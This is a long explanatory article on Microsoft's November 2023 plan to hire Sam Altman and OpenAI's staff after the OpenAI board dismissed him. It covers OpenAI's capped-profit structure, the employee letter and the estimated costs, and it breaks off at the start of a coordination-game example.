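# Microsoft's Offer to Absorb OpenAI's Staff in November 2023

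## OpenAI, Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the charity that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, spent the weekend preparing a subsidiary that could employ him. On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and join him there. The transfer never took place. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had voted him out gave up their seats.

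For a few days, OpenAI, a leading AI developer, came close to becoming part of Microsoft, its main investor, without being bought. How close it came depends partly on arrangements made long before that weekend, beginning with the unusual company OpenAI set up in 2019.

### A charity with a company beneath it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. They created a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money and offer employees something like start-up equity, but which capped its backers' returns (OpenAI, 2019). Control stayed with the nonprofit, whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting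 that this mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK Competition and Markets Authority, gives the clearest account of who controlled what. The authority investigated the partnership after the events of that November. OpenAI, Inc., a charity whose directors formed the nonprofit board, was at the top of the structure. It wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the business. The business consisted of a holding entity, OpenAI Global, LLC, and an operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC. OpenAI GP was responsible for strategy, management and daily operations, and it answered to the nonprofit.

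TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a further holding company that pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors and owned most of OpenAI Global, while Microsoft had a minority economic interest. Someone could therefore have a large claim on OpenAI's profits but no say in who ran it. Under a clause of the operating agreement quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain, the company's duties to the mission and to OpenAI's Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

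OpenAI negotiated the profit cap with each investor. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and any further returns would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues in a July 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The technology news site GeekWire found the email in later court filings. Hood expected Microsoft to profit mainly by selling cloud computing to OpenAI.

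Employees held a similar stake. Most start-ups grant shares or options, but OpenAI granted profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on its future profits. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an outside reconstruction, is the main source for the order of payment. By its account, the earliest investors and employees would be paid first, up to a 100-fold return. Microsoft would then take most of the profits until it recovered its principal, and would continue to share in them until it reached its own cap. A PPU's value therefore depended entirely on OpenAI's expected future profits, and a board that put the mission first had no duty to protect that value.

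This structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock (OpenAI, *Our structure*) and dropped the caps (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*).

### What Microsoft's money bought

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA redacted the 2021 figure, which GeekWire gives as up to $2 billion, but put the total at $13 billion. Microsoft received a capped share of the profits and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and became its exclusive supplier of computing.

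By November 2023 Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no right to appoint a director at the operating business, OpenAI GP LLC or the nonprofit. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to name one director of the nonprofit, but it never did, and the January 2023 agreements no longer included the option. Microsoft made by far its largest investment in OpenAI that same month. The CMA mentions the removal of this right in a footnote and gives no reason for it.

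Microsoft did have a set of vetoes. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, lists "Major Decisions" that needed the limited partners' approval, including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Partners' votes were weighted by the money they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it, so nothing on the list could pass without its consent. The 2023 agreements likewise limited investors' votes to what the CMA classed as typical financial protections. Such rights let an investor block a sale of the company, but they do not let it choose the chief executive or require the board to tell it before dismissing one.

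Microsoft had more influence over OpenAI than its formal rights suggest. Mira Murati, who later became OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that a $100 million revenue target dominated the company in 2022. Altman had told her that OpenAI needed to reach it to keep Microsoft investing. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI's policy since 2019, the lowest of the three levels of control in UK merger law, but did not control that policy.

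### Four votes out of six

At the start of November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the nonprofit's bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any director by written consent, without a formal meeting or advance warning. Sutskever and the three outside directors therefore had enough votes to remove Altman or Brockman.

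Four votes had become a majority only after Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board earlier in 2023. With them in place, a majority would have taken five. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A Microsoft director would not necessarily have saved Altman, because four votes out of seven is still a majority, and directors who kept their discussions from Altman and Brockman could also have kept them from Microsoft's nominee.

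OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had dismissed Altman because it concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the directors in carrying out their responsibilities. The announcement included no examples.

Toner and McCauley later gave fuller explanations under oath. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley spoke of lies, "repeated crisis events" and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, Piedmont Exedra reported. She said that a nonprofit board could supervise the company only if its chief executive kept it informed, and that the directors had come to doubt they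 could trust what Altman told them.

One grievance was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner and McCauley learned of from screenshots on social media. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about it. Microsoft does not seem to have been a factor in the decision to dismiss him. The CMA examined internal documents from both companies and found that the dismissal was unconnected with their partnership.

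Much of the written case against Altman came from Sutskever. The three independent directors, most likely D'Angelo in particular, asked him for supporting screenshots, and he compiled a 52-page memo. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and believed that Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought termination was appropriate. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

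The memo consists of many small episodes. In one, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in connection with GPT-4 Turbo. The DSB was a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. In another, according to Sutskever, Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. One section covers alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she gave Altman critical feedback. Sutskever also claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once led, had pushed him out for similar conduct.

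Nearly all of this reached Sutskever through Murati, who supplied most and perhaps all of the screenshots. The Y Combinator story was her report of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. He did not ask Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo episode either. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it "didn't occur to me". He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had.

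By 2025 Sutskever thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and he said he had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did not take the accusations back. When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no. At the trial in May 2026 he again confirmed that Altman had pitted executives against one another, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. Altman told the same court that he was honest and trustworthy.

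The memo is good evidence of what two of OpenAI's most senior people believed about their chief executive, and of the information the board had. It is much weaker evidence that any one episode happened the way Sutskever described it.

### Friday 17 November 2023

On Thursday evening the four directors told Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, that they were about to dismiss Altman. Murati, rather than the board, told Microsoft. She called Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, ten to fifteen minutes before Altman got the news. "Mira sounded like she had been run over by a truck," Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend, in an email quoted by GeekWire. The CMA found that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the public announcement.

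At noon Pacific time Altman joined a video meeting with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. Sutskever called Brockman shortly afterwards. Brockman had lost his board seat, but the directors wanted him to stay on as president. This account of both calls comes from Brockman's posts that night, as reported in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023). OpenAI published its announcement at once and held an all-staff meeting at two o'clock. Microsoft told reporters by email that it "remains committed to Mira and their team".

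Within hours Brockman had written to employees that "based on today's news, i quit". SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reports that three more people resigned the same day: Pachocki, the director of research, whose treatment by Altman was described in Sutskever's memo, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. A "whole horde" of employees, in Scott's words, had contacted Altman and Brockman to say that they would resign too. Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way".

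### *Musk v. Altman* as a source

Much of the inside story comes from a lawsuit about a different matter. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and Microsoft was among the defendants. The case made hundreds of internal emails, text messages and depositions public, but Musk's side chose many of them, and GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200, cautions that they are a partial record selected to support his claims. The court did not decide what they prove. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors never weighed the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, and Law360's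 *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that they did not reach the question of whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted. Messages sent during the week itself deserve more trust than the recollections, two years later, of people with a stake in the outcome. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and assumed that OpenAI was paying his lawyers. The CMA decision is a useful check on both the messages and the testimony because it draws on company documents that Musk's lawyers did not select, although the CMA redacted many passages before publication.

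## How Microsoft built a company to hire OpenAI's staff

On the Friday of the dismissal, Microsoft maintained publicly that little had changed. Nadella told customers that the company had "a long-term agreement with OpenAI with full access to everything we need". Microsoft (2023) later collected this and his other statements, with their dates, on its blog. In *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, an analysis for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2023) read Nadella's statement as a warning that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI if it had to.

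Nadella did not wait long to prepare for that possibility.

### Saturday: an idea and a set of papers

At 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday 18 November, less than 20 hours after the board dismissed Altman, Nadella texted him asking if he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. "Good," Nadella wrote. "Call when done. I have one idea." GeekWire found the exchange among the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*. Nadella did not put the idea in writing, but it was most likely the company that his lawyers had drafted by that evening. Altman was already talking to the directors who had removed him, so the negotiations over his return and Microsoft's work on an alternative overlapped from the first morning.

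At 8:25 p.m. Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, about a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stood for Responsible Artificial Intelligence). Smith said the legal work was complete and Microsoft could file the papers with Washington State's Secretary of State as soon as the office opened on Monday morning. Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and do whatever else was necessary to get it running and support Altman. Smith wrote that Microsoft was "ready to go if that's the direction we need to head", and Altman replied "kk".

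A corporation begins to exist only when the state accepts its articles of incorporation, a short founding document that a large legal department can draft in hours. Microsoft would then have bought the new company's shares for cash to give it money to spend. The new company would also have needed officers, a payroll, employment contracts, and agreements giving it access to Microsoft's computing and technology. Nearly all the work of setting up a research laboratory was still to come. The paperwork probably mattered less to Altman than the support of Microsoft's chief executive and its most senior lawyer, who had both told him in writing that Microsoft would back him.

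Some later accounts say Microsoft moved even faster than it did. *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026), an AFP news agency report published by Gulf News, describes the subsidiary as "already established" on the morning after the dismissal. The American Bazaar says the legal work was finished within 24 hours of the dismissal. But when Smith's message reached Altman, about 32 hours after the dismissal, Microsoft was still waiting for a government office to open before it could complete the paperwork. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) is closer to the documents, reporting only that Nadella had lawyers draw up paperwork for a new company by 18 November.

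### Sunday night: the announcement

Late on Sunday, Microsoft was reportedly still trying to get Altman and Brockman back into OpenAI (Robison, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). The board refused and replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

Nadella announced the hires on X at about 3 a.m. Eastern on Monday, a few hours before the US stock market opened (Fortune, 2023). He wrote that Altman, Brockman and unnamed "colleagues" would join Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team", and that Microsoft would move quickly to provide the resources they needed. In the same post, he said that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. Altman replied that "the mission continues".

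In another post, addressed to Altman, Nadella named him "CEO of this new group". He said Microsoft had learned how to let founders build "independent identities and cultures" within the company, citing the code-hosting service GitHub, the professional network LinkedIn, and Mojang Studios, which makes the game *Minecraft*.

The examples give a fair idea of the independence Nadella had in mind, but the transaction would have been different. Microsoft had bought all three from their owners as working businesses with products and customers. Microsoft RAI Inc. would have started with neither, and its value would have depended on who joined.

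### Monday and Tuesday: the offer to everyone else

In television interviews on Monday, Nadella avoided choosing between the two outcomes. He told CNBC that OpenAI's employees could decide whether to stay or move and that he was "open to both options", NBC Bay Area reported. On Bloomberg TV he said, "Irrespective of where Sam is, he is working with Microsoft." The New York Times' *How Microsoft’s Satya Nadella Kept the ‘Best Bromance in Tech’ Alive* (2023) adds that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance, though he did not specify them. "Surprises are bad," he said. By Monday evening it was less clear that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft at all.

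Most of OpenAI's staff had signed the employee letter threatening to follow them. On Tuesday, Kevin Scott responded on X that anyone who needed it had "a role at Microsoft that matches your compensation", as quoted in The Hill's *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*. This was the broadest promise Microsoft made that week, but Scott did not say whether "compensation" included employees' profit participation units (PPUs), how Microsoft would value them, or how long an employee would have to stay to collect. Altman was still negotiating his return to OpenAI, according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*.

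Microsoft was setting up space in LinkedIn's San Francisco offices, a ten-minute drive from OpenAI's main building, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Microsoft prepares for influx of OpenAI employees* (2023). It was also preparing desks, Mac computers and "training clusters", the groups of linked processors on which developers train AI models. Lawyers and personnel staff were standing by to process the new arrivals. CNBC, whose source confirmed the offices, laptops and standby staff, did not mention the clusters but reported that Microsoft was preparing for hundreds of people.

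The clusters would have been by far the hardest part to supply. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified at the 2026 trial that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Any cluster ready within days was therefore probably existing capacity taken from another use. It might have let researchers start work, but training a successor to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have taken far more computing power. Patel and Nishball estimated that Microsoft was buying more than 400,000 AI processors for the following year, and they expected Microsoft to send some to the new team.

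### Whether Altman ever worked for Microsoft

By Tuesday night Microsoft had drafted the papers for a company, given Altman private assurances, announced that he was coming, offered jobs to his colleagues and begun preparing their desks. But neither GeekWire's review of the exhibits nor the coverage of Nadella's testimony mentions a filing with the state, a transfer of money to Microsoft RAI Inc., a signed employment contract or anyone on the payroll. Microsoft may have filed the papers on Monday without attracting notice, but a filing alone would have created a company with no money or staff.

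Robison's headline said that Microsoft "hires" Altman, and many people believed that it had. Nadella used the future tense, writing that Altman and Brockman "will be joining". Altman described only a decision to join. On Tuesday night he wrote that "when i decided to join msft on sun evening," it was clearly the best path for him and the team, and that with a new board in place he was looking forward to returning to OpenAI. The company that Smith had designed for him could not have employed anyone before Monday morning, and by Tuesday Altman was in talks about going back to OpenAI.

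Altman almost certainly accepted a job at Microsoft but never started it. He could have signed a contract with Microsoft itself over the weekend, but nobody has produced one. Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had been preparing contingency plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Nadella's description fits the evidence better than the headlines did.

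### The $25 billion estimate

Staff were the plan's main expense. According to GeekWire, Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their compensation and unvested equity. Equity vests as an employee completes the required years of service, and someone who resigns normally forfeits whatever has not vested. OpenAI staff who left for Microsoft would have lost their unvested PPUs. They would probably have kept their vested ones, but the value of those would have been uncertain after OpenAI lost most of its workforce.

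Reports differ on what the figure covered. The American Bazaar lists salaries, stock packages and "equity expectations". AFP describes it as the cost of acquiring the equity stakes of everyone who followed Altman, and attributes the estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders. Reports also differ on the amount. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at trial an offer of "up to $29 billion". The higher number may be the top of a range, but no published account reconciles the two. Both are safer to treat as estimates than as offers, since Scott's public promise contained no total.

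OpenAI had about 770 employees, and a planned sale of staff-held units valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft's own market value on that Monday was about $2.8 trillion. Set against those numbers, the two estimates work out as follows:

| | $25 billion | $29 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average per OpenAI employee | $32 million | $38 million |
| Share of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation | 29% | 34% |
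| Share of Microsoft's market value | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Ordinary pay can explain only a small part of the estimate. If all 770 employees had earned $1 million a year for four years, Microsoft would have paid them about $3.1 billion. The rest has to be equity. But 29% of OpenAI's value is a lot for unvested units alone, which suggests that the estimate also covered units that staff already owned, as AFP's version implies.

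The average of $32 million is a poor guide to what a typical employee would have received. Patel and Nishball wrote that "key employees" each had units about to be worth $10 million or more. If $10 million was enough to make someone a key employee, most of their colleagues must have held far less than $32 million, and a small number of very large stakes must have made up much of the total.

Figures from the 2026 trial suggest how large those stakes were. Gulf News reports that Brockman's was worth $30 billion, and Wang reports that Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion. The same fractions of an $86 billion company come to about $3 billion and $700 million. This conversion is rough because it ignores new share issues, later grants and the 2025 restructuring, but it implies that Brockman and Sutskever would have accounted for about 15% of the $25 billion.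 An engineer who had joined that summer would have had a much smaller stake.

Patel and Nishball expected Microsoft to replace the PPUs with its own stock, which would vest over several years. Spread evenly over four years, $25 billion is $6.25 billion a year, and anyone who left early would have forfeited their unvested stock. Microsoft's existing shareholders would have borne most of the cost, through a dilution of their holdings by about 1%. Patel and Nishball also raised the possibility that the subsidiary would issue its own equity. That would have been one practical reason to create a separate company, since staff could then have owned part of their own laboratory instead of a tiny fraction of Microsoft.

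### Why Nadella made the offer

Nadella told the jury on 11 May 2026, "We wanted to hang on to the band," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He said he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. He also did not want the rest of the staff to "get picked off by these recruiters", according to testimony reported by Luciano-Adams. CRN reported that executives at Salesforce and Nvidia had approached OpenAI's staff before Scott made his offer.

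In his deposition, Nadella called the hiring plan "definitely not my preferred thing". He said he had chosen it "in a world of bad choices", and that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave and "go to our competition".

Microsoft had a lot to lose because it had built its main AI products on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that it had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an internal email of April 2022, he had already written that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft, then a small supplier, for the operating system of its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later outgrew it. If OpenAI's researchers had left for Microsoft's rivals, Microsoft would still have had the models they had already made, but not the people most likely to make the next ones.

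For Altman, joining Microsoft also had an advantage over founding another company. Patel and Nishball estimated that a new start-up would have lost more than a year, partly because it would have struggled to get enough computing power.

Nadella had reasons to present himself as reluctant. Microsoft was a defendant at the trial, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff described Nadella as instrumental in Altman's return, which Nadella denied having demanded. The words and actions of Nadella and his colleagues in November 2023 mostly support his account of the hiring plan as a fallback. Smith's message on Saturday was conditional. Microsoft was reportedly still working for Altman's reinstatement on Sunday, and on Tuesday Axios reported that Microsoft would be "just fine" with his return to OpenAI under a reconstituted board.

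Nadella also testified that he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". This explanation is harder to accept, because the directors had little hope of controlling their staff while Microsoft was offering every one of them a job at the same pay.

### Friday's fall and Monday's record

Microsoft's shares fell from $373 to $367 within minutes of the dismissal on Friday. At midday on Monday they reached a record high of $378. Jones (2023) calculated that the company had gained $63 billion in market value since Friday's close. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the hiring a "World Series of Poker move for the ages".

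Monday's $63 billion rise in Microsoft's market value overstates what shareholders gained from the weekend's events. Divided among 7.429 billion shares, it comes to about $8.50 a share, which puts Friday's close at roughly $369.50. The shares had traded at $373 before the board's announcement. From that price, the gain was about $5 a share, or $37 billion, and the other $26 billion recovered Friday's loss. Some of Monday's rise may also have been unrelated to OpenAI.

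The timing of Nadella's announcement probably helped Microsoft's shares. Robison wrote that the board's refusal to take Altman back had set them up for a potentially "calamitous" opening on Monday, and Nadella posted his alternative about six hours before trading began. Investors did not know the plan's price, because the $25 billion figure became public only through the later litigation. But they could see that Altman seemed to be going to Microsoft, and Ives had stressed in his note the risk that he would go to a competitor.

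### The claim that Microsoft was getting OpenAI for nothing

Many people thought that Monday that Microsoft was in effect acquiring OpenAI for free. The New York Times wrote, more cautiously, that Nadella could rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft "and not lose much time or money". Microsoft already had rights to the technology and owned the computers, and the staff were offering to come.

The claim is partly right, because there was no seller to pay. To buy OpenAI outright at $86 billion, Microsoft would have had to compensate the nonprofit and the other investors as well as the staff. If it only hired the staff, it would have owed the nonprofit and those investors no purchase price. By Microsoft's own estimate, hiring most of OpenAI's workforce would have cost less than a third of investors' valuation of the whole company.

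That is a large discount, but $25 billion was also nearly twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. Jones pointed out that Microsoft would also have had to fund the new laboratory and might still have owed OpenAI billions under their existing contracts. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had most likely received only part of the $13 billion by then.

Hiring OpenAI's staff would also have damaged Microsoft's existing stake in the company. In January 2023 Smith had sent Microsoft's board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment. That return depended on OpenAI's future profits, which would have been hard to earn without its researchers and engineers. Microsoft would have fully owned whatever the new laboratory produced, with no cap on its profits and no nonprofit with a prior claim to them. But it would have been trading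 a stake in a company with a hugely popular product for a new unit without one, since ChatGPT and its subscribers would have stayed with OpenAI.

Competition law was a further risk. Microsoft had kept its stake just under 50% partly because it feared that majority control would attract antitrust regulators, people familiar with the deal told The New York Times. On 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's reinstatement, the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft had increased its control over OpenAI by helping to bring him back, even though OpenAI's staff had stayed where they were. If several hundred of them had moved into LinkedIn's offices, Microsoft could have expected at least as much scrutiny.

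## The employee letter and how credible its threat was

Microsoft's desks, laptops and estimated $25 billion were useful only if OpenAI's staff were willing to come. The main evidence that they were is the letter most of them signed on Monday 20 November. It is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because employees could have lost a great deal by leaving but gave up very little by signing.

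### What the staff wrote

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter in full. The signatories addressed it to OpenAI's board and accused the directors of undermining the mission in how they removed Altman and Brockman, of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI, and of negotiating in bad faith with its executives. They objected that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days and that it had told the leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They did not dispute the board's charge that Altman had not been candid.

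The employees who signed the letter complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. Sutskever, who signed, had written a 52-page memo of evidence for the three independent directors, and Murati, who also signed, had supplied most of its screenshots. The complaint may still have been accurate, since the directors do not seem to have shown the memo to the leadership team. Most of the signatories probably did not know the memo existed.

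The staff demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Hurd, a former congressman, had left OpenAI's board earlier that year. The staff did not specify whether Altman and Brockman should get their board seats back as well as their jobs, and they did not ask for any change to the nonprofit's control of the company.

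The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and then that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. The second statement sounds more like a commitment, but neither was binding. The letter contained no deadline, and a signatory who stayed at OpenAI would have broken no contract.

In the letter, the staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft had not said so publicly, and Scott did not make his open offer until Tuesday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Microsoft declined to comment on the letter, though an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the board had received it. On Monday evening, Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, could still cite only the letter as a sign that Microsoft might take everyone.

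The assurance was probably genuine. A Financial Times report, carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, dated Microsoft's commitment to hire any willing employee to Sunday. Altman and Brockman, who were dealing with Nadella directly, could have passed it on. So could Murati, who exchanged text messages with him between Friday and Monday, according to The Verge Today (2026). But on Monday the staff had only a private promise, without terms, that most of them had heard second-hand.

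### From 500 signatures to 747

The number of signatures rose throughout Monday, which explains most of the disagreement between reports. At 10:45 a.m. Eastern time, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported more than 500 in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. By 6:43 p.m., Jones reported more than 700. People with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day. Some of the 23 who had not signed may have been on leave or asleep.

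Reporters also disagreed about how many people OpenAI employed. Hetzner and Ivanova put the staff at 700, while Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* put it at roughly 770. Five hundred signatures come to 71% of the smaller figure and 65% of the larger. The Verge Today's later count of "more than 750" may include people who signed on Tuesday. These numbers all support the conclusion that nearly everyone signed, and 747 is the most precise figure with a stated time.

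### Who organised it and who signed

It remains uncertain who organised the letter. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that she understood one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft it. She did not name the firm or her source, and the claim is unconfirmed. It is plausible, because the investors, like the staff, wanted Altman back. Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were all working towards his return, according to a Bloomberg report that the South China Morning Post carried as *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

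OpenAI's own executives had at least as much to do with the letter. Much of it recounts their talks with the board, including remarks that only people close to those talks could have heard. The staff had also acted together before the letter came out, when many of them posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered several with heart emojis. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her account is second-hand, but it fits the other signs of a campaign by the leadership and its supporters to encourage staff who were already angry.

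Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported that Murati and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, both signed. Sutskever's signature was the most surprising. On Friday he had told Altman that the board was firing him, and on Monday he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. By signing, he demanded that every director resign, including himself, though the Financial Times noted that he had not said he would leave the board.

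Sutskever also co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI systems under human control. At most 23 employees did not sign, so most of the company's safety researchers very probably signed too. They may still have been unhappy with what followed. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors appointed after Altman's return worried her because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. A safety researcher could have doubted Altman and still signed, reasoning that if the leading models were going to be built at Microsoft, it was better to be there than at a company everyone else had left.

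### What made it easy to leave

California law made a mass departure possible. It voids nearly all non-compete clauses, the contract terms that bar employees from working for a competitor after they leave. In a state that enforced them, OpenAI could have asked a court to keep its researchers out of Microsoft's laboratory for months. Employment in California is also generally "at will", so most staff did not owe OpenAI a notice period and could resign and start at a rival the same day, provided they took no confidential material.

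Money was the other condition. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises a Business Insider report that put OpenAI's base salaries at $300,000 or more, with a typical equity package of $2 million over four years. Microsoft could easily match that, but the expensive part was compensating employees for the growth in the value of their older grants.

### What held people back

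An employee two years into a typical grant would have had half of it vested, worth $1 million at its original value, and would have forfeited the other half by resigning. They could have lost the vested half too, because OpenAI's exit terms at the time required departing employees to sign a general release, a waiver of legal claims against the company, within 60 days or forfeit their vested units. Anyone who left for Microsoft would have had to settle those terms with a company still controlled by the directors they had just called incompetent.

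PPUs were also hard to sell, because staff could turn them into cash only in tender offers that OpenAI arranged. Thrive Capital was leading one such offer at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. It was in its final stages and could have been complete by December, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. Only the week before, investors had been privately offering blocks of OpenAI's equity at valuations above $100 billion, so staff had good reason to think their units would sell.

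A payout a few weeks away would normally have been a strong reason not to resign, but that weekend it gave employees a reason to rebel. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. That night it appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. On Monday, with Altman apparently bound for Microsoft, Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without him. Thrive had not yet wired the money, but a person with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that it was pressing ahead on the assumption that Altman could be lured back. Employees who wanted to sell therefore needed Altman to return, and signing the letter was the most direct way to press for it.

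Work visas were a smaller obstacle. An H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled foreign workers in the United States, ties its holder to one employer. A new employer must file its own petition before the holder can start work, and someone who resigns first usually has up to 60 days to find a new employer. Microsoft files such petitions routinely, but Microsoft RAI Inc. could not have filed any before it legally existed, so visa holders would probably have had to join Microsoft itself or wait. Jones reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered a job to any OpenAI employee whose visa the turmoil put at risk.

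### A coordination game

For most employees, the value of staying depended on what their colleagues did. OpenAI was the leading AI developer with 700 people, but with 70 it would have had a well-known website and too few people to build the next model. Economists call this a coordination game. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

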